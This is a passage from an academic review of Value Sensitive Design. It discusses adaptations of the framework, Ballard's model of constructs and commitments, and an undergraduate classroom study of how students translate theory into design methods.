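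The practical benefit of using an ethical theory is less certain. Only two of Cociancig and Heuer's 37 studies took their values from an explicit ethical theory. The reviewers concluded that the theory's only practical effect was to replace VSD's suggested list of values with another list and an order of priority. Jacobs and Huldtgren think designers lack such an order, so this effect is useful, if modest. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022) raises a doubt about van Wynsberghe's version, which rests on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Her version seems to assume that these elements, together with close attention to context, will resolve any conflict. But a nurse with two patients to lift may be unable to attend equally to both.

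### Adaptations and rivals

Several researchers have responded to the criticisms by changing VSD. The published adaptations test Hendry and colleagues' claim that the framework can absorb changes without losing its integrity. Friedman and Hendry's criterion in their book is that an extension should leave VSD's critical elements intact.

Jacobs followed up the earlier criticism with *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020), which adds the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities to VSD. Nussbaum thinks everyone ought to have these capabilities, which include life, bodily health and emotions, to live with dignity. The clinic's designers would ask whether priority for regulars left newcomers less able to look after their health, not only how strongly each group felt. Jacobs keeps the three kinds of investigation and adds a version of van de Poel's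 hierarchy. In the article's model, Capability Sensitive Design adds a theoretical construct and a method, and fits easily into VSD. Few researchers have used it, though, so there is little evidence of whether it leads to better decisions.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, adapt VSD for systems that learn. They imagine a tax office that trains a program to pick out returns for closer inspection. Its designers value freedom from bias, so they remove ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can stand in for it. The program may still learn a biased rule that inspectors cannot easily detect, in which case good work before release is not enough to protect that value.

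Umbrello and van de Poel change VSD in three ways. They add principles for socially beneficial AI to guide the step from values to requirements. They separate values that a design should promote, such as public health, from those it must respect, such as human autonomy. And they extend VSD over the whole life of the system, so that designers keep monitoring it and redesign it when needed. Monitoring after release would fit the article's model well, as a new commitment that experience with learning systems has made necessary.

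Umbrello and van de Poel's process is harder to reconcile with the formative account. Its four phases are analysing the context, identifying values, formulating requirements, and building and testing prototypes. Designers may repeat the cycle, but the requirements depend on the results of the first two phases. Hendry and colleagues think VSD is adaptable because it doesn't specify inputs and outputs for each step, whereas Umbrello and van de Poel specify some of them. They apply their process to a German coronavirus app only in retrospect, so the example cannot show whether the added structure would have improved the design.

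Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026), in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, go further and treat VSD as a template. Designers choose a political philosophy that suits the community they are working with, take a list of values from it, and carry out the three investigations. Their example, Dependency-Sensitive Design, starts from the philosopher John Rawls's list of primary goods, which includes freedom of movement and income. It adds a good proposed by Eva Kittay, that people receive care when they depend on others and support when they care for dependants. So far this version is only a proposal.

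It would change the clinic's project considerably. The philosophy would supply the moral premise that the article leaves unstated, because it would treat the daughter who drives her father as a carer with a claim to support. But Maocheia-Ricci and Law let the designers choose the philosophy, and a clinic that chose a different one might owe her less.

All three adaptations keep VSD's investigations and its concern for stakeholders, so by Friedman and Hendry's criterion they are extensions. Other work is harder to classify. In *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design* (2019), Reijers and Gordijn present their approach as an alternative to VSD, with virtue instead of value as the central notion. Conwill and colleagues describe it as incorporating virtue ethics into VSD, and the article does not settle which description is right.

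The adaptations therefore support the article's claim of stability mainly for VSD's method. Designers can keep the same three investigations while greatly changing the ethical content, so two teams using versions of VSD may reach opposite conclusions about what they owe the same person.

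## Using the model to learn value sensitive design

Hendry and colleagues offer newcomers to VSD very little. They suggest in one sentence that the model might help people learn the approach, by guiding them through the main accounts of VSD or helping them examine research papers, but they do not show how to use the model to read a paper. They add a few sample heuristics, such as the one about early stakeholder analysis, but a researcher unsure where to begin would need more.

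Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, give much more practical advice. They describe 14 methods that researchers invented or substantially adapted for VSD. They advise beginners to start with whatever is most central to their work, whether a value, a technology, a policy or a context of use. One team started with homeless young people and the value of safety, then studied how mobile phones might help. Another started with implanted heart devices and the lives of patients who have them, and questions about values soon arose. The next steps they advise are to identify stakeholders, list benefits and harms, match these to values, define the values and look for tensions. A beginner could follow these steps as a procedure, although Friedman and colleagues warn that "no simple algorithm or checklist will suffice".

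### Reading a method with the model

A learner can use the model as a reading guide by taking one method from the survey and sorting its parts into the six elements. Value dams and flows is a good method to try. It rules out strongly opposed options (the dams) before favouring popular ones (the flows).

The theoretical construct behind this method is that values do not exist in isolation, so supporting one affects others, and people's values can conflict. The theory-to-practice commitment is harder to find because Friedman and colleagues write only that VSD "engages constructively with the tensions". The learner has to turn this into a statement that designers must look for conflicts between values and deal with them constructively. The method is the two rounds of selection. The heuristic is that objections from about 7 to 10% of stakeholders are enough to rule out an option, though the right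 threshold is still an open research question. The method has no toolkit of its own, but the researchers who used it for implanted heart devices showed patients rough mock-ups, including a bracelet with a password on it, which fit the article's definition of a toolkit. The practice-to-theory commitment stays blank until a project produces a finding that does not fit the construct.

Suppose the clinic's team asks 200 people about text reminders that state the reason for a visit, and 18 of them, or 9%, strongly object. The team would drop the idea at a threshold of 7% and keep it at 10%. Suppose also that only five of the 200 are relatives who drive patients to the clinic, and all five strongly object to another feature. They are 2.5% of the sample, too few to block the feature on their own at either threshold. A learner who has sorted the method would see that it also depends on the commitment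 to indirect stakeholders, because the result changes with who takes part and whether the team counts each group separately.

Other entries in the survey are harder to sort. The survey lists the Envisioning Cards among its 14 methods, but the 2021 article classes them as a toolkit. The survey also lists "co-evolution of technology and social structure" as both a construct and a method. The learner has to separate the construct, which is the claim that designers can shape laws, policies and norms as well as technology, from the method, which is the activity of designing them together. The thought this requires is probably the main benefit of reading with the model.

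### Ballard's advice on constructs and commitments

In the 2023 dissertation, Ballard generalised the model so that designers could use it with theories from any field. Designers first need to word a construct so that it is abstract enough to apply to many design situations and specific enough to be informative. "Privacy is important" is too broad, because it doesn't define privacy or specify to whom it is important. "Users can disable data sharing in the privacy settings" is too narrow, because it assumes a particular solution. Ballard's preferred construct, that people manage their personal information differently in different contexts, falls between the two. For the clinic, "waiting matters to patients" would be too broad and "patients can see waiting times on the home page" too narrow. "People who phone and people who book online may wait different lengths of time" would be about right.

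Designers translate a construct into a commitment by completing a sentence with what they know about the world and what they know they must do to account for it in design. For example, Ballard took from a book by the Buddhist teacher Pema Chödrön the construct that nothing is permanent, yet people keep making things in the hope that they will last forever. The commitment is that designers must accept that everything ends and be intentional about the ending. The sentence makes translation easy to teach, but it hides the moral claim that translation adds, because "we know we must" presents a duty as knowledge.

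Ballard illustrates the whole model with Harper, a fictional designer at a consulting firm that has won a contract to redesign a government agency's website. The contract requires the firm to consider a wide range of stakeholders, and Harper does not know where to begin. Harper takes VSD's construct of direct and indirect stakeholders and turns it into a commitment to engage both groups throughout the project and, where possible, to favour solutions that work for all of them.

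The contract also requires co-design, in which stakeholders help design the product. Harper had planned to invite only people who would use the website. Checking this plan against the commitment, Harper notices that it leaves out the parents of underage users and people who use the agency's services but have no internet access. Harper brings in several groups and adds value dams and flows. During the work, some participants raise problems related to their individual or community identity, so Harper revises the construct to cover identity as well as role.

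The scenario clearly shows how commitments can expose a gap in a plan. But Ballard words Harper's revised construct as "we must engage both direct and indirect stakeholders", which is a commitment by the dissertation's own definitions. If one of the model's developers can confuse constructs with commitments, students probably will too.

### The classroom study

Ballard tested the model in an undergraduate elective on time and design, taught remotely to 35 students from January to March 2021. The students did three exercises in random groups, each during a class of just under two hours, and wrote a short reflection after each one. The exercises became progressively less structured.

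In the first exercise, ten groups redesigned an internet-connected device using new Envisioning Cards that Ballard had written about materials and time. The cards supplied the theory, so students only had to apply it. One group used a card about impermanence to propose a compostable dispenser for pet treats.

In the second exercise, eight groups drew a journey map, which is a timeline of a user's experience with a product. They then took a construct from one of five course readings, translated it into a commitment and changed the map to reflect it. In the third exercise, nine groups did the same with a design method of their choice. One of them chose field observation and a reading by Sarah Sharma, who argues that people experience time differently depending on how the market values their labour. The group decided that designers should observe several people instead of one, and also observe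 them away from the original site.

Ballard selected excerpts from the groups' work and the reflections, then sorted them into four categories. Students were "designing with theory" if they made a relevant change, "thinking" with it if they made relevant notes but changed nothing, and "talking" with it if they reported a relevant discussion. The remaining excerpts showed misunderstandings.

| Exercise | Groups | Excerpts | Designing | Thinking | Talking | Misunderstanding |
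|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envisioning Cards | 10 | 54 | 33.3% | 40.7% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Journey maps | 8 | 36 | 52.8% | 41.7% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Method of choice | 9 | 33 | 54.5% | 21.2% | 0% | 24.2% |

Ballard adds the first three categories together and reports that students used theory in 79.6%, 97.3% and 75.7% of the excerpts. The 97.3% may be slightly too high, because the four percentages for that exercise add up to 102.9%. This suggests that one of the categories has one excerpt too many, and the correct figure could be as low as 94%.

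The groups in the last two exercises also produced 17 pairs of constructs and commitments. Twelve of the constructs clearly matched the reading. Nine of the commitments were clearly sound, and another six were partly sound.

A second coder checked a sample of these judgements. Ballard measured agreement between the coders with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69, 0.70 and 0.78 for the excerpts from the three exercises, which is good. For the constructs and commitments it was 0.53, and the second coder had looked at only 30% of the pairs, or about five. The results for translation, the part of the model that matters most here, are therefore the least reliable.

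Counting each kind of error once per group, Ballard found three errors in the first exercise, three in the second and nine in the third. The most common error, with five cases, was misreading a text or card. One group, for example, read about the hidden material costs of computing but replaced paper notes with digital tools without considering the materials those tools require. Four constructs did not match the reading, and in two of these cases the commitment was wrong as well. One group credited Sharma with a view about the speeding up of time that Sharma criticises, and concluded that designers should check whether people seem to be in a hurry. Two other groups came close to a relevant idea but missed the point. In the last exercise, one group chose something that was not a method and another made no change to its method.

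The other two groups with mistaken constructs still wrote usable commitments and made design changes that fitted the reading. Ballard takes this as an early sign that the model supports translation even when students get the theory wrong. But the students may have taken their ideas directly from the reading and written a construct only because the exercise required one.

The high percentages are shares of the excerpts that Ballard selected, so they do not measure how many students succeeded. A group that discussed a card but changed nothing also counts as having used theory. Designing with theory, a stricter test, accounts for a third of the excerpts in the first exercise and just over half in the other two.

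Ballard acknowledges that the study covered a single small class with short exercises, and does not generalise from it. Ballard also taught the class and had helped to develop the model, but did not look at the students' work for the study until after submitting their grades. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Students in earlier years had found adapting methods particularly difficult, and a comparison with their work might have shown whether the model made it easier. The study also tested only the direction from theory to practice, so no student had to revise a construct in response to a design finding. The readings were mainly about time and materials, so it is unclear how much the students learned about VSD itself.

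### Steps for beginners

One student wrote that the last exercise would have seemed "incredibly difficult" without the steps, and called them "a great set of instructions to help someone slowly learn the method". This praise is odd because Hendry and colleagues use the model to explain how VSD guides designers without prescribing steps.

The steps came from the exercises, in which Ballard had students choose a reading, state a construct, translate it and adapt a method, in that order. The model also works in reverse, but a teacher can reasonably fix the order of an exercise without claiming designers should always work that way. Ballard compares the gradual loosening of the exercises to taking the training wheels off a bicycle.

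Still, the student's remark supports the critics who think beginners need more procedure. Misunderstandings rose from 5.6% of excerpts when everyone adapted journey maps to 24.2% when groups chose their own method. The last task was also harder in other ways, so the rise does not prove that structure prevents mistakes. But it is plausible that beginners learn VSD best when a teacher first makes it prescriptive. VSD could still be formative, since that depends on what the framework requires of designers, but the flexibility that Hendry and colleagues count as a benefit would then mostly help people with some experience. Any clear worksheet might have helped these students as much as the model did.

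### Ten heuristics for adapting methods

Ballard gave the students seven heuristics for the third exercise and later expanded them to ten, arranged roughly in the order of the work:

1. Choose constructs that suit the goals of the project.
2. Follow your intuition about which methods and constructs to combine.
3. Translate the construct into a commitment.
4. Treat the adaptation as a design process, producing many ideas before narrowing them down.
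5. Identify the method's assumptions.
6. Add adaptations in layers if a commitment does not fit at first.
7. Examine what the method produces and ask what is missing.
8. Break the method's usual form if necessary.
9. Accept that a subtle change is sometimes enough.
10. When in doubt, try the adapted method on a few examples.

The sixth came from Ballard's difficulty fitting Sharma's ideas into a journey map, which usually follows a single user. Another reading, about maintenance and repair, suggested adding the people who fix the product. With them on the map, a designer could ask whose time the product takes up and whether that is fair.

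Students named "identify assumptions" as useful 12 times, more than twice as often as any other of the original seven heuristics. They named the heuristic about translation, which comes most directly from the model, only three times. Perhaps they took translation for granted because the exercise already required it. But much of the help may have come from advice that a teacher could give without the model. Ballard settled on the final ten heuristics after the course, so the students did not test the complete set.

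### Other ways of teaching VSD

Ballard's study appears to be the only classroom test of the model so far, although teachers are still looking for better ways to introduce VSD. Pouwels and van Turnhout (2025) also aim to consider people who do not use a technology, but they argue in *Scaffolding Solution-Oriented Ethical Design Reflection* that frameworks such as VSD "often fall short in helping students".

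In *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*, Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024) recommend the early chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning as an introduction, and build their lessons around its example of an office display of a public plaza. Students list the stakeholders, with their values and the likely benefits and harms, and then build one of van de Poel's values hierarchies for a value such as productivity. Most courses have no room for all three kinds of investigation, but Gammon and colleagues think that even partial attempts help students see how technologies embody values. They also suggest assessing students by comparing their current work with their earlier work. This would have strengthened Ballard's study, because it could have shown whether the students improved.

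*Judgment Call*, a card game Ballard helped create for industry teams, offers another way to learn value sensitive design. Each player draws a star rating, a value and a stakeholder, and writes a review of a technology that fits all three, such as a bystander's one-star review of the transparency of facial recognition. In the dissertation, Ballard uses the game to explain the practical side of the model. The steps for writing a review are the method, the cards are the toolkit, and the tips in the instructions are the heuristics.

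*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a digital version of the game for students with little design experience. AI agents based on large language models support the students' first attempts to discuss ethical concepts in design. Students can play such a game without learning the terms of Hendry, Friedman and Ballard's model, so the model may be more useful to the people who design teaching materials than to the students who use them.
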